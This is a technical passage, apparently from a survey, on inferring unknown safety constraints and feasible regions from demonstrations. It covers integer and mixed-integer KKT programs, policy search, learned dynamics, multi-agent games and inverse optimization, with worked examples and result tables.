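A cheaper alternative has at least one unsafe point, but the learner usually doesn't know which. Chou and colleagues express this as an integer program. They divide the space into G cells and give each cell z a variable O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The program looks for values that meet two requirements:

- for every demonstration, the sum of O(z) over the cells it visits is 0;
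- for every cheaper alternative, the sum of O(z) over the cells it visits is at least 1.

Suppose a cheaper path passes through two cells, A and B, that no demonstration has visited, and all its other cells are known to be safe. The program then requires O(A) + O(B) ≥ 1, so at least one of the two is unsafe. If a later demonstration passes through A, then O(A) must be 0, and B must be unsafe. A demonstration can therefore show that a cell is unsafe without going near it, by showing that the other possible cells are safe.

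Each solution of the program is one member of the version space, and a cell is guaranteed unsafe only if it equals 1 in every solution. A cell that no demonstration has visited cannot be guaranteed safe, because changing its value from 0 to 1 doesn't violate either requirement. On a grid with no assumptions about shape, cheaper alternatives can therefore expand only the guaranteed-unsafe region.

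With a narrower constraint class, cheaper paths not taken can enlarge both the guaranteed-safe and guaranteed-unsafe regions. Suppose the unsafe set is known to be a single interval on a line. Demonstrations show that positions 2 and 8 are safe, and a cheaper alternative shows that some point between them is unsafe. The unsafe interval cannot extend past 2 or 8, so everything below 2 and above 8 is guaranteed safe. This makes a mistake about the demonstrator's motives more dangerous. If the demonstrator avoided the stretch between 2 and 8 for some other reason, and the true unsafe interval is from 9 to 10, the learner will certify that interval as safe.

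In one experiment, Chou and colleagues used cells that were ranges of slope, each 0.005 wide, instead of places. A robot crossed hilly ground where it would slip if the slope reached 0.05, and their program recovered this limit exactly from one demonstration.

Dividing a continuous space into cells can also introduce errors. The guarantee requires every cell to be entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and every trajectory to have a recorded point in each cell it crosses. If a trajectory breaks the rule between two recorded points, the program will attribute the violation to another cell on its path. In Chou and colleagues' experiment with a simulated car, this kind of error caused a few cells outside the true unsafe set to be labeled guaranteed unsafe. They prove a bound on how far such cells can be from the true unsafe set, but in that experiment the bound was 8.2 units on a map about 8 units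 wide, so it ruled out almost nothing. Recording points more finely removes this source of error.

### Why short detours reveal more than long ones

Suppose the grid has 25 cells, and a cheaper alternative passes through 7 of them, with the two at the ends known to be safe. At least one of the five in the middle must be unsafe. This eliminates only the candidate unsafe sets that contain none of those five, which are 2²⁰ of the 2²⁵ possible sets, or about 3%. If the alternative had only one undecided cell, that cell would have to be unsafe, which would eliminate half of the possible sets. In general, an unsafe trajectory with k undecided cells eliminates 1/2ᵏ of the possible sets.

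Chou and colleagues therefore change only a short stretch of the demonstration at a time. If only one point moves and the new trajectory is cheaper, that point's new position must be unsafe, as with the stopping point in the two-step example.

One way to do this is to sample full trajectories with most of their points held in place. It is faster to sample only the short stretch, and compare its cost with that of the stretch it replaces. This shortcut requires the cost to be strictly monotone. Let h(c, x, u) be the running total after an agent that has already spent c takes action u in state x. The condition is that

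c₁ < c₂ implies h(c₁, x, u) < h(c₂, x, u).

In other words, a reduction in cost early in the trip is never lost later. Any cost that is a sum over steps, such as path length or fuel use, meets this condition.

Lowering the cost of one stretch does not always lower the cost of the whole trajectory. For example, a hiker may want the highest point of the walk to be as low as possible. If the highest pass is in the second half, the hiker has no reason to take a lower route through the first half, so the learner cannot conclude that the lower route was forbidden. With costs that aren't monotone, lowering the cost of one stretch could even raise the total.

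### Counting the possibilities on the 5×5 grid

In the 5×5 grid with the U-shaped obstacle, the agent could move to any of the eight neighboring cells. The grid was small enough for Chou and colleagues to list every shorter path instead of sampling. They counted the possible unsafe sets after each demonstration to show how much the shorter paths added.

| Demonstrations | Cells visited so far | Sets that fit the safe paths | Sets that also fit the cheaper alternatives |
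|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 13 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 15 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 17 | 256 | 3 |

After one demonstration, the cheaper alternatives had ruled out about 96% of the sets that would have remained if we had known only that the demonstration was safe. After two, they had ruled out almost 99%.

After that, each demonstration divides both counts by four, which is exactly what visiting two new cells would do alone. If the later demonstrations had also produced useful cheaper alternatives, the last column would have fallen faster than the one next to it. So by the second demonstration the learner had already found all six cells it could prove unsafe, and the other two demonstrations only added safe cells.

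The agent in this test was a perfect optimizer with a known cost, on a grid where the learner could check every alternative path. The counts therefore show how much a learner can infer from lower-cost paths under ideal conditions. A learner that has to sample those paths will usually infer less.

### Searching for better policies instead of sampling trajectories

Keeping every consistent constraint is sometimes less useful than making a good guess. Chou and colleagues also had their program choose a single map, preferring those in which neighboring cells have the same label. On a finer grid with a U-shaped obstacle, the chosen map matched the true obstacle exactly, while the guaranteed-unsafe cells covered much less of it. But this choice relies on the preference for smooth shapes and is not guaranteed to be conservative.

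Later researchers kept the idea of the cheaper alternative but dropped the set. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) wanted to learn constraints for simulated four-legged robots whose state has about 30 numbers and whose runs last 1,000 steps or more. Covering the space of all such trajectories with hit-and-run samples is impractical, so they use reinforcement learning to search for a policy that earns more reward than the demonstrator, then look for a hazard score that explains why the demonstrator didn't use it.

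The method alternates between the two:

1. Guess a hazard score from the class of candidates.
2. Find the policy with the highest reward among those that are no more hazardous than the demonstrator, according to this guess.
3. Choose a new hazard score that makes the policies found so far look as hazardous as possible compared with the demonstrator.
4. Repeat, and keep the hazard score that does best on held-out data.

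If the true hazard score is in the class, at least one guess leads to a policy that earns as much as the demonstrator and is almost as safe on average. The possible excess hazard shrinks toward zero with more rounds. This guarantee doesn't require the demonstrator to have been optimal, a point Kim and colleagues credit to an anonymous reviewer. The demonstrator always passes its own safety test in step 2, so the best policy found there earns at least as much as the demonstrator. If the demonstrator missed a better safe policy, the learner may wrongly forbid it, but this doesn't make the learned behavior more hazardous.

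The tradeoff is that the method returns a single constraint instead of guaranteed-safe and guaranteed-unsafe regions. Its guarantee covers expected totals rather than individual runs, and if it learns from only one task, the guarantee applies only to that task. The learner may also choose a constraint that forbids everything the demonstrator didn't do.

Kim and colleagues tested this in a maze of 100 cells with ten possible goals along one side. A learner that saw demonstrations for only one goal marked 15 open cells as walls, including seven of the ten goals. Learning a separate constraint for each goal and averaging them didn't help much. A single constraint trained on demonstrations for all ten goals matched the true maze in every cell.

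They also prove that, with enough tasks drawn at random from some distribution, the learned constraint works well on average for new tasks from the same distribution. Identifying the constraint exactly would require as many different optimal demonstrators as there are state-action pairs, each constrained by the limit. Kim and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic and also unnecessary, because a planner only needs the constraint to be right in places where the reward would lead it. That is reasonable for a robot that keeps doing similar tasks, but less reassuring when an unusual task makes a new part of the space attractive.

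Their comparison with Chou's method is harder to interpret because they replaced hit-and-run sampling with policy search and the integer program with a regression. This modified version learned an inaccurate position limit that led to serious violations, while their own method recovered the limit. The result shows that sampling better behavior once and fitting a single constraint to it can fail. It doesn't test Chou's original integer program or a learner that keeps every constraint that fits.

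### Counterfactuals from learned dynamics

Both of these approaches need a way to try out alternatives, such as equations of motion or a simulator. CF-KKT, the method Zhang and colleagues present in their October 2026 paper, needs neither. It learns a model of the dynamics from the safe demonstrations and uses it to predict what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted differently.

The program takes a 24-step window from a demonstration and creates 64 variations by adding random noise to the controls. It scores each variation by running it through the learned model, adding up the reward, and adding an estimate of the future reward from the final state. It scores the demonstrator's own controls the same way and keeps the variations that score higher.

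This method also changes a short stretch of a demonstration. In Chou's version, the changed stretch must rejoin the original path so that the rest of the trip stays the same. Here it can end elsewhere, because the estimate of future reward accounts for the difference.

Zhang and colleagues prove that any higher-scoring variation has at least one unsafe step if the demonstrator is globally optimal, the model is exact, and the future reward is the most the agent could still earn safely.

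In practice, the model and the estimate of future reward are both neural networks, so the proof no longer applies. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the selected variations against the true constraints in five simulated robot tasks, and found that between 92% and 100% of the variations contained an unsafe state. This is a good rate for training data, but a single false label can eliminate the true constraint from a version space.

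Chou's integer program requires at least one unsafe cell on each unsafe trajectory. CF-KKT instead trains the constraint network to give each unsafe variation a high average score over its steps, because this makes training smoother. In the hopping-robot task, about a quarter of the states in the selected variations were safe, so this training also pushes the network to forbid some safe states.

The resulting constraints were still more useful than those of ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from fixed data. Policies trained with CF-KKT's constraints spent 35% to 97% fewer steps in violation, depending on the task. CF-KKT learned from safe demonstrations only, while ICSDICE also used 200,000 recorded steps of possibly unsafe behavior. But CF-KKT's policies were not strictly safe. They averaged from about 3 violations per 1,000-step run for one walking robot to 74 for another.

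Zhang and colleagues also trained the network on only the safe demonstrations and the better-scoring variations. In test data where 26% to 77% of the steps were safe, depending on the task, this network allowed only 1% to 15%. Its training did too little to stop it from forbidding unfamiliar behavior. When they added the conditions that a locally optimal demonstration has to satisfy, the network allowed 20% to 68%, much closer to the true shares. On two of the five tasks, however, it was still only a little better than chance at telling safe steps from unsafe ones.

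## How do the conditions for local optimality narrow the possible constraints?

Hit-and-run sampling is slow for robots with complicated dynamics, and its conclusions are sound only if the demonstrator came close to the best route overall. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, avoid both problems by considering only small changes to the demonstration. If the demonstrator didn't make a small change that would have lowered the cost, a constraint must have blocked it right where the demonstration passed. The learner therefore doesn't have to search for other trajectories.

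The driver's northern route around the lake was longer but locally optimal, so the learner infers nothing about the southern road.

### The four KKT conditions

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions describe locally optimal solutions. A ball rolling downhill in a fenced field comes to rest either at the bottom of a hollow or against a fence, which pushes back as hard as the slope pulls. In an optimization problem, the cost corresponds to the height and the constraints to the fences.

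Write each limit as a function g that must not be positive, and each equation that must hold, such as the dynamics, as h = 0. Every limit has a multiplier λ, which is the strength of its push, and every equation has a multiplier ν. A locally optimal trajectory ξ then satisfies four conditions:

1. Feasibility: g(ξ, θ) ≤ 0 and h(ξ) = 0. The trajectory obeys every limit and every equation.
2. Nonnegative multipliers: λ ≥ 0. A limit can push the trajectory back toward the allowed side, but it cannot pull it toward the forbidden side.
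3. Complementary slackness: λ · g(ξ, θ) = 0. A limit pushes only if the trajectory touches it, which makes it an active constraint.
4. Stationarity: ∇c(ξ) + λ∇g(ξ, θ) + ν∇h(ξ) = 0. The symbol ∇ stands for the slopes in all directions, so this means that the pull of the cost and all the pushes cancel out.

The multiplier ν can have either sign, because an equation blocks movement in both directions. If there are several limits, each has its own λ, and the fourth condition adds up all the pushes.

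The conditions can fail in unusual cases. If the rule "x must be 0" is written as x² ≤ 0, the slope of x² at 0 is zero, so no multiplier can balance a nonzero slope in the objective. The "mild regularity conditions" in textbooks rule out cases like this.

A planner computes a trajectory from known limits, whereas the learner infers the limits from a trajectory, so ξ is now given and θ, λ and ν are the unknowns. The version space F contains every θ for which some choice of multipliers satisfies all four conditions. All demonstrations share the same θ, but each has its own multipliers.

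### Finding a limit from one demonstration

Suppose an agent picks a number x as close to 10 as it can, so its cost is (x − 10)², and the unknown rule is that x may be at most θ. Then g = x − θ, which has slope 1, and stationarity becomes

2(x − 10) + λ = 0.

If the agent picks 6, λ must be 8. Since λ isn't zero, complementary slackness requires 6 − θ = 0, so θ is exactly 6. This one demonstration therefore determines the whole constraint, with everything up to 6 safe and everything above it unsafe. Because λ is 8, raising the limit slightly above 6 would lower the agent's cost by about 8 times the increase.

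If the agent picks 10, the number it wanted, λ is 0 and complementary slackness holds for any θ. The only remaining condition is feasibility, which requires θ to be at least 10. Numbers up to 10 are therefore guaranteed safe. Nothing is guaranteed unsafe, because the agent's choice doesn't show whether there is a limit above 10.

If the agent picks 12, λ has to be −4, which the second condition rules out. F is then empty, so one of the learner's assumptions is false. Perhaps the agent was aiming for a number other than 10.

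The same reasoning works in two dimensions. In the earlier two-step example, the robot stopped at (1, 1), and the cost of stopping at (x, y) was 2(x − 1)² + 2y² + 2. At (1, 1), this cost has a slope of 0 in the x direction and 4 in the y direction, so the robot would have lowered its cost by moving straight down if nothing had blocked it. If the unsafe set is a box with horizontal and vertical sides, only its top side can block that move, so the top must be at y = 1. The learner still doesn't know how far down the box reaches, because even a very thin box would have blocked the move.

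A locally optimal demonstration satisfies the KKT conditions under the true parameter θ*, so θ* is in F and both guaranteed regions are still conservative. Some trajectories that aren't locally optimal, such as local maxima of the cost, can also satisfy the conditions. This can leave extra constraints in F, which makes the guaranteed regions smaller but not wrong.

### Encoding a box as a mixed-integer program

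With one limit and one number, the conditions can be solved by hand. An obstacle is harder because there is more than one way to be outside it. A point is outside a two-dimensional box if it is left of the left side, right of the right side, below the bottom, or above the top. A linear program cannot express this "or" because all of its inequalities must hold at once.

Chou and colleagues therefore use a mixed-integer program. For every point of the demonstration and every side of the box, they add a variable z that is either 0 or 1. They also choose a large number M, say 1,000. For the right side, the program requires

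x ≥ θ_right − M(1 − z).

If z is 1, the point must be to the right of the box. If z is 0, x only has to be at least θ_right − 1,000, which is always true on a small enough map. Another inequality requires at least one of the four z's to be 1.

Complementary slackness is also an either/or condition, because either the multiplier is zero or the gap between the point and the side is zero. Two more 0-or-1 variables express this:

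- λ ≤ M z₁
- gap ≤ M z₂
- z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1

For a box, at least one side has to meet this condition, and only the sides that do can contribute a push to the stationarity equation. The program marks them with another 0-or-1 variable, q, so stationarity now contains the product of q and the push L. A linear program can't multiply two unknowns, but here there is a way around it. The program replaces the product with a new variable r and requires

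- −Mq ≤ r ≤ Mq
- L − M(1 − q) ≤ r ≤ L + M(1 − q)

The first line makes r zero when q is 0, and the second makes r equal to L when q is 1. The replacement is exact as long as L always lies between −M and M. If M is too small, the program could exclude the true θ, and the guarantee would fail.

Using the local optimality conditions requires many binary (0-or-1) variables. A demonstration with 50 points and a single two-dimensional box needs 800, and the number grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations. A few informative demonstrations are therefore much better than many uninformative ones.

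The encoding works for any number of boxes, and for other shapes whose sides can shift but not turn. Enough of these shapes can approximate any unsafe set, although the program may become too slow. The boundary can also be curved if the unknown number only shifts the value at which the limit applies. In one test, where the rule was a fourth-degree polynomial in x and y with one unknown constant, two demonstrations were enough to recover the safe and unsafe sets completely.

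### Why a relaxation keeps the guarantee

If the sides can turn, the direction in which they push depends on θ, so the stationarity equation contains λ multiplied by part of θ. Because both factors can take any value in a range, the trick with r is no longer exact.

Chou and colleagues relax the problem for constraints whose formula is linear in θ, such as a line with unknown slope or an ellipse with unknown proportions. They replace the whole product with a free variable that must be zero unless the demonstration touches the boundary at that point. The program still requires a boundary wherever the demonstration needs a push, but it no longer requires the push to be at right angles to the boundary.

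For example, suppose a robot is trying to get as close as possible to (0, 0), and the safe points are those with a₁x + a₂y ≥ 1, where a₁ and a₂ are unknown. The robot stops at (1, 1). Under the full KKT conditions, the boundary must be perpendicular to the direction from (1, 1) to (0, 0), so it is the line x + y = 2. The relaxed program requires only that the boundary pass through (1, 1), so it keeps lines with many different slopes.

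Relaxing the conditions greatly reduces what the learner can certify. Under the full conditions, every point is either guaranteed safe or guaranteed unsafe. Under the relaxed conditions, the learner can classify only the points on the diagonal through (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the robot heads for (1, −1) in a second demonstration and stops at (2, 0), the boundary must pass through that point too, and only one line passes through both points. The learner therefore needs one more demonstration than under the full conditions.

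Relaxing the conditions preserves the guarantee. Every θ that satisfies the full conditions also satisfies the relaxed ones, so the relaxed version space contains the original one, including θ*. Enlarging F can only shrink the guaranteed regions, so they remain conservative. This proves the relaxation theorem.

The relaxed program can't be relied on to recover θ, but it can test whether a given point is guaranteed safe or unsafe. In a simulation where a robot arm had to keep a heavy object out of an elliptical zone around some glassware, these tests recovered both regions in full from two demonstrations.

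### Choosing from a list of candidates

Researchers in inverse optimal control were already using the KKT conditions to learn costs when they knew the constraints. Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger (2018), in *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task*, extended this to learning costs and constraints together. They compute the convex hull of all the recorded data and treat each of its faces as a candidate constraint. Then they solve for the cost weights and the multipliers. They keep a face as a constraint only if its multipliers add up to more than a chosen threshold.

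Because the data fix the candidates in advance, the program needs no 0-or-1 variables. If the cost is a weighted sum with unknown weights, the problem is convex, which makes it much easier to solve.

Menner and colleagues tried this on a simulated pendulum whose motor could apply a torque of at most 5 newton-meters in either direction. When a recording included a period at the upper limit, the method identified that limit as a constraint. When it didn't, the highest recorded torque was a candidate with a multiplier of zero, and the method correctly dropped it. The motor never reached the lower limit, so the method didn't identify it.

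Dropping candidates is reasonable when the goal is to predict behavior, as it was in this work. In one study, three people each moved one end of a jointed object 15 times. Including the identified constraints, mostly on shoulder movement, lowered the average prediction error by 17% to 25%.

Dropping a constraint because its multiplier is zero can be dangerous. For the agent that wanted 10 and picked 10, the only candidate is x ≤ 10. Its multiplier is zero, so the method would drop it and return a model with no upper limit. A planner using this model would accept 12, even though the true limit might be 11. A learner that keeps F still has every θ from 10 upward, so it certifies only numbers up to 10.

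A convex hull also can't describe an obstacle that the agent goes around. Chou, Ozay and Berenson's program searches all values of θ rather than a fixed list, and it can represent non-convex safe sets.

Not every KKT method keeps F. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023), for example, estimates linear constraints by finding the values that come closest to satisfying the KKT conditions, so it gives one answer and no guaranteed regions.

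### A bartender and a quadrotor

Chou and colleagues compared their KKT method with the trajectory-sampling method they had published in 2019, using two difficult simulated tasks.

In the first, a robot arm with seven joints had to bring a drink to a customer without spilling it, hitting the bar or the cabinet, or coming too close to the customer. Fifteen numbers were unknown: six for how far the cup could tilt or turn, five for the bar top and cabinet, and four for the customer's personal space. People recorded five demonstrations in virtual reality, and the learner assumed they were trying to keep joint movement small.

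The KKT program took 17.2 seconds on a laptop. Its guaranteed-safe and guaranteed-unsafe regions matched the true safe and unsafe sets completely. The sampling method learned the limits on the cup's orientation fairly well, but didn't identify the bar top and cabinet as unsafe and certified only part of the safe set.

One reason is that the whole arm has to avoid the furniture, not just the hand. Representing the arm by 18 points made the sampling method's program 18 times as large, which limited how many sampled trajectories it could use. The human demonstrations also weren't optimal, so some trajectories with lower objective values than the demonstrations were safe, and labeling them unsafe led to errors.

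Imperfect demonstrations are a problem for the KKT method too, because there may be no θ that satisfies the conditions exactly. In the bartender test, the program looked for the θ that came closest. The conservativeness theorem doesn't cover this version, so the perfect result is encouraging but was not guaranteed. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) deals with noisy recordings, which are a general problem for KKT methods.

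The second task was to fly a quadrotor carrying a delicate load between buildings. This time there were 23 unknown numbers:

- ten for the positions and heights of two buildings
- six for how far the quadrotor could tilt or turn
- six for how fast it could rotate
- one for the strength of its controls

The researchers generated six demonstrations by computer, so these were locally optimal. The exact program took 19.4 seconds. It began with one box for the buildings and added a second because no single box could satisfy the KKT conditions.

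The sampling method had an advantage here because it was given the exact cost function, while the KKT method was given only a range for each weight in that function. The two did about equally well on some of the simpler limits, such as those on rotation speed, but the sampling method did worse on the buildings and on the unsafe sets generally.

A quadrotor's controls change its acceleration, so changing one position affects the rest of the flight. That makes it hard to find a trajectory with a lower objective value that proves one particular state unsafe. With so many unknown limits, the sampling method also couldn't identify which one such a trajectory had violated, and small changes in the data could lead it to pick a different one.

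A learner that had every lower-cost alternative to a globally optimal demonstration would certify at least as much as the KKT method, but a sampler finds only a small fraction of them. These results therefore don't mean that small changes carry more information than lower-cost alternatives. The same researchers developed both methods and compared them on two tasks, so the comparison is more useful for explaining why sampling struggles on complicated robots than for estimating how large the difference usually is.

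### Learning the dynamics first

The KKT method needs the derivatives of the dynamics and therefore the equations of motion, whereas a sampler can use a simulator instead.

In the paper that introduced CF-KKT, Zhang and colleagues also removed this requirement, by using the slopes of the dynamics model they had learned from the demonstrations. They tested this on four simulated robots, with one demonstration and one unknown number for each. The number was the squared radius of an obstacle for the swimmer and the quadcopter, and the lowest allowed position for the two running robots, HalfCheetah and BlockedAnt. On the running robots, the researchers again used ICSDICE for comparison.

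| Robot | True value | KKT with learned dynamics | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.04 | 0.0484 | not tested |
| Quadcopter | 64 | 64 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | −3 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| BlockedAnt | −3 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

Three of the four KKT estimates are close. Zhang and colleagues link the large error for BlockedAnt to its demonstration, which didn't fit the KKT conditions well. That estimate is too strict, whereas the ICSDICE estimate would let the robot go almost a full unit past the true limit. But the program returns a single value of θ instead of F, and nothing guarantees that its estimates will never be too loose.

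### Several agents at once

Two drones that must keep their distance share a constraint that either can satisfy by moving away. Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025) extended the KKT method to such cases in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*. They assume that the recorded trajectories form a local Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could lower its own cost by slightly changing its path while the others kept to theirs.

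Each agent's path then satisfies its own set of KKT conditions, with the other agents' paths held fixed. The learner is given every agent's cost and dynamics, and it keeps each θ for which every agent's conditions hold in every demonstration.

For example, suppose two agents are on a line. Agent 1's target is 0 and agent 2's is 1, and each agent's cost is its squared distance from its target. Agent 1 must stay at least θ₁ meters from agent 2, and agent 2 must stay at least θ₂ meters from agent 1. The learner sees them at 0 and 2.

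Agent 1 is exactly where it wants to be, so its multiplier is 0, and the learner finds out only that θ₁ is at most 2. Agent 2 has been kept 1 meter from its preferred spot. Its stationarity condition is

2(x₂ − 1) − λ₂ = 0,

which gives λ₂ = 2. Its limit is therefore active, and θ₂ is exactly 2.

The true value of θ₁ might be 1 or 1.5, and Zhang and colleagues prove that more equilibrium demonstrations by the same pair would not show which value is correct. Agent 2 always keeps them at least 2 meters apart, so agent 1's weaker rule never affects what they do. This doesn't matter while the two agents work together, since a distance of 2 meters satisfies both rules. But if agent 1 later works with a less cautious partner, the learner can certify only distances of 2 meters or more, even if 1 meter would be safe.

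The guarantees are the same as for a single agent. The true θ satisfies every agent's KKT conditions, so it is in F, and the regions are conservative. The relaxation theorem also holds. The regions now consist of joint trajectories of all the agents, because whether one agent's path is safe depends on where the other agents are.

In simulations where each agent had to keep a fixed distance from the others, the program took 0.03 seconds for 2 agents and 6.24 seconds for 100. It was slower with box-shaped limits, taking 5.37 seconds for 10 agents.

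With three quadcopters, the method recovered all the distance limits exactly from a demonstration in which the limits were active. The single-agent method from 2020 had to treat two of the quadcopters as moving obstacles, and it failed to recover the third one's limit. It also gave a stationarity error of 1.8 instead of the zero expected for an optimal demonstration, wrongly implying that the demonstration was suboptimal.

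Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with one that represents collision avoidance as a penalty in each agent's cost and learns the size of the penalty. Over 100 demonstrations with different starts and goals, the penalty method was faster, averaging 69 milliseconds against 99. But 36% of its plans broke the distance limit, and none of the plans based on the learned constraints did.

In tests with two real ground robots, the recorded paths were not perfect equilibria, and the method recovered a box-shaped constraint less accurately than in simulation. Plans that stayed within the learned safe region still kept the robots far enough apart.

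## How does operations research recover feasible regions from observed decisions?

Operations research uses mathematics to plan things such as truck routes, diets and power generation. Planners normally start with a cost and a list of constraints, and compute the best decision. In inverse optimization, they start with decisions people have already made, and look for a cost, a set of constraints, or both, that would make those decisions the best ones available.

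In operations research, a decision is a single point, such as the amount of each food in a meal, rather than a trajectory. Operations researchers call allowed decisions feasible, so their feasible region is the safe set.

*Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021), a review of the field, defines the inverse-feasible set as all the parameter values that make an observed decision exactly optimal. This is the version space of a learner that has seen one optimal decision. Most methods then pick a single member of the set, such as the one closest to an earlier estimate. According to the review, inverse reinforcement learning developed alongside inverse optimization with little exchange between the two.

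### The cone of costs that fit a decision

In the classic problem, the learner knows the constraints but not the costs. Suppose a canteen plans a menu with x portions of fish and y portions of beans. It must serve at least 4 portions in total, at least 1 of them fish, and y can't be negative. It chooses 1 portion of fish and 3 of beans, which is a corner of the feasible region. If the canteen spends as little as it can, the learner can infer that a portion of fish costs at least as much as a portion of beans.

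For linear problems, the KKT conditions require the cost vector to be a sum of the active constraints' coefficients, each multiplied by a number that isn't negative. Two constraints are active at (1, 3). They are x ≥ 1, with coefficients (1, 0), and x + y ≥ 4, with coefficients (1, 1). The prices must therefore be

λ₁(1, 0) + λ₂(1, 1) = (λ₁ + λ₂, λ₂), with λ₁ ≥ 0 and λ₂ ≥ 0.

So fish costs at least as much as beans. A price of 5 for fish and 2 for beans fits, but swapping those prices doesn't, because the canteen could then have saved money by serving only fish. The prices that fit form a cone, a wedge that starts at zero and extends without limit, because doubling both prices doesn't change which menu is cheapest.

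A menu of (2, 2) would reveal more about the prices, because only x + y ≥ 4 is active there. The cone shrinks to a single direction, so the two prices must be equal. At (3, 3) no constraint is active, so only prices of zero fit, and those would make every menu optimal. Researchers exclude this trivial answer by fixing the length of the cost vector, as in *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* (Babier, Chan and colleagues, 2018).

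If the canteen serves (1, 3) one week and (3, 3) the next, no nonzero prices make both menus optimal. Babier and colleagues handle such data by choosing the cost vector with the smallest total error. They used this method to plan radiotherapy, where several machine-learning models had each predicted a suitable dose for the same patient. They treated the predictions as decisions and found one set of cost weights as a compromise between them.

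### Learning the constraints instead

Now suppose that the learner knows the cost but not all the constraints. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh (2020), in *Inferring Linear Feasible Regions using Inverse Optimization*, study this for linear problems with several observed decisions. Experts have judged all the decisions feasible, and all of them answer the same problem. The researchers call the cheapest one the preferred decision. A region is consistent with the data if

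- it contains every observed decision;
- it satisfies any constraints the learner already knows;
- no point in it costs less than the preferred decision.

The other decisions only have to be feasible. This is a weaker assumption than the one Chou and colleagues make for trajectories, where every demonstration is optimal or nearly optimal for its own task.

The learner writes each unknown constraint as a·x ≥ b and must find the coefficients a and the number b. If they were all zero, the constraint would be 0 ≥ 0 and exclude nothing. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh rule this out by requiring the vector a to have length 1, which also keeps x + y ≥ 4 and 2x + 2y ≥ 8 from counting as different constraints. They assume the cost vector isn't zero, since otherwise every feasible decision would be optimal.

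The obvious way to make the preferred decision optimal is to impose its optimality conditions, but this makes the problem hard to solve because the conditions multiply the unknown coefficients by unknown multipliers. In a test with 19 decisions and six unknown constraints, a commercial solver failed to find the best answer in most cases.

Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh found a way to avoid the products. Write x⁰ for the preferred decision and c for the cost vector. Every consistent region lies inside the half-space

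c·x ≥ c·x⁰,

because a feasible point outside it would be cheaper than x⁰. The learner can therefore add this inequality to the known constraints without losing any consistent region. Once it is there, x⁰ is automatically optimal, and the only remaining requirement is that each unknown constraint allows all the observed decisions. The program no longer multiplies unknowns by each other.

Requiring a length of 1 can still complicate the program, so in their experiments the researchers required the coefficients to add up to 1 or −1 instead. This simpler rule excludes any constraint whose coefficients add up to 0, such as "at least as much fish as beans".

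### Three regions from three decisions

Suppose the cost is x + y, there are no known constraints, and the learner has seen the decisions (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3). Their costs are 4, 4 and 6, so either of the first two can be the preferred decision.

A region defined by linear constraints is convex. Every consistent region therefore contains the triangle with these three corners, so the triangle is guaranteed feasible. Every consistent region also lies in the half-plane x + y ≥ 4, so all points with x + y < 4 are guaranteed infeasible.

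The learner can't certify anything else, because the triangle and the entire half-plane are both consistent regions. Any point in the half-plane but outside the triangle, such as (4, 4), is feasible according to one and infeasible according to the other.

| Decision | Cost | In the triangle? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 2.5) | 5 | yes | guaranteed feasible |
| (1, 1) | 2 | no | guaranteed infeasible |
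| (0, 4) | 4 | no | ambiguous |
| (4, 4) | 8 | no | ambiguous |

Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh prove in general that every consistent region contains the convex hull of the decisions and lies inside the half-space. They use this result to simplify their program rather than to certify points, but it implies that points in the hull are guaranteed safe and points outside the half-space are guaranteed unsafe.

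The learner doesn't need to know how many constraints there are. Even if it allows only one unknown constraint, it can place that constraint to exclude any given point outside the triangle, so the guaranteed regions stay the same. But in Chou and colleagues' method, allowing too few boxes could make the guarantee false.

The guarantee that the triangle is feasible is more trustworthy, however, because it requires only that the three decisions were feasible and the true region is convex. The claim about x + y below 4 also requires that the lowest-cost decision so far has the lowest cost possible, which is doubtful if nobody was trying to minimize this cost.

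Suppose a fourth decision, (1, 2), is observed at a cost of 3. The learner had certified (1, 2.5) as infeasible because it costs only 3.5, but that point is now guaranteed feasible because it lies halfway between (1, 2) and (1, 3). The method does not flag the earlier mistake, because it just makes (1, 2) the new preferred decision. A learner that required (1, 3) to be optimal would have detected a problem, because no region would fit.

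### Why a single point settles where the violation is

When a robot passes up a trajectory with a lower objective value, the learner still has to work out which point on it is unsafe. Here each alternative is a single point. The decision (1, 1) has an objective value of 2, lower than that of the preferred decision, so (1, 1) itself must be infeasible. The learner doesn't have to search for such alternatives, since one inequality describes all of them. It still doesn't know which constraint (1, 1) violates. The true region might have a single constraint, x + y ≥ 4, or two constraints whose boundaries meet at the preferred decision. The difference matters if one of the constraints later changes, but not for deciding whether (1, 1) is feasible now.

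Convexity can even rule out points that have a higher objective value than the preferred decision. Suppose the objective is to minimize x² + y², and the best feasible decision is (2, 2), with a value of 8. The point (3, 0) has a value of 9. But if it were feasible, every point between it and (2, 2) would be too, including (2.2, 1.6), which has a value of only 7.4. So (3, 0) must be infeasible.

Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi (2022), in *Learning Acceptability Criteria from Good and Bad Decisions*, prove that for any convex cost, every consistent region lies on one side of the line, or flat surface, tangent to the cost's contour at the preferred decision. In the example, this line is x + y = 4.

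### Learning from rejected decisions

Most of the methods so far learn from safe behavior alone. Some professions also record decisions that an expert rejected, such as a radiotherapy plan that an oncologist sent back to the planner. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi extended their approach to learn from both accepted and rejected decisions.

Accepted decisions must satisfy every constraint, and each rejected decision must violate at least one. As in Chou's integer program, binary variables encode the second condition. If the constraints are linear, the learner needs at most one new constraint per rejected decision, plus one to make the preferred decision optimal.

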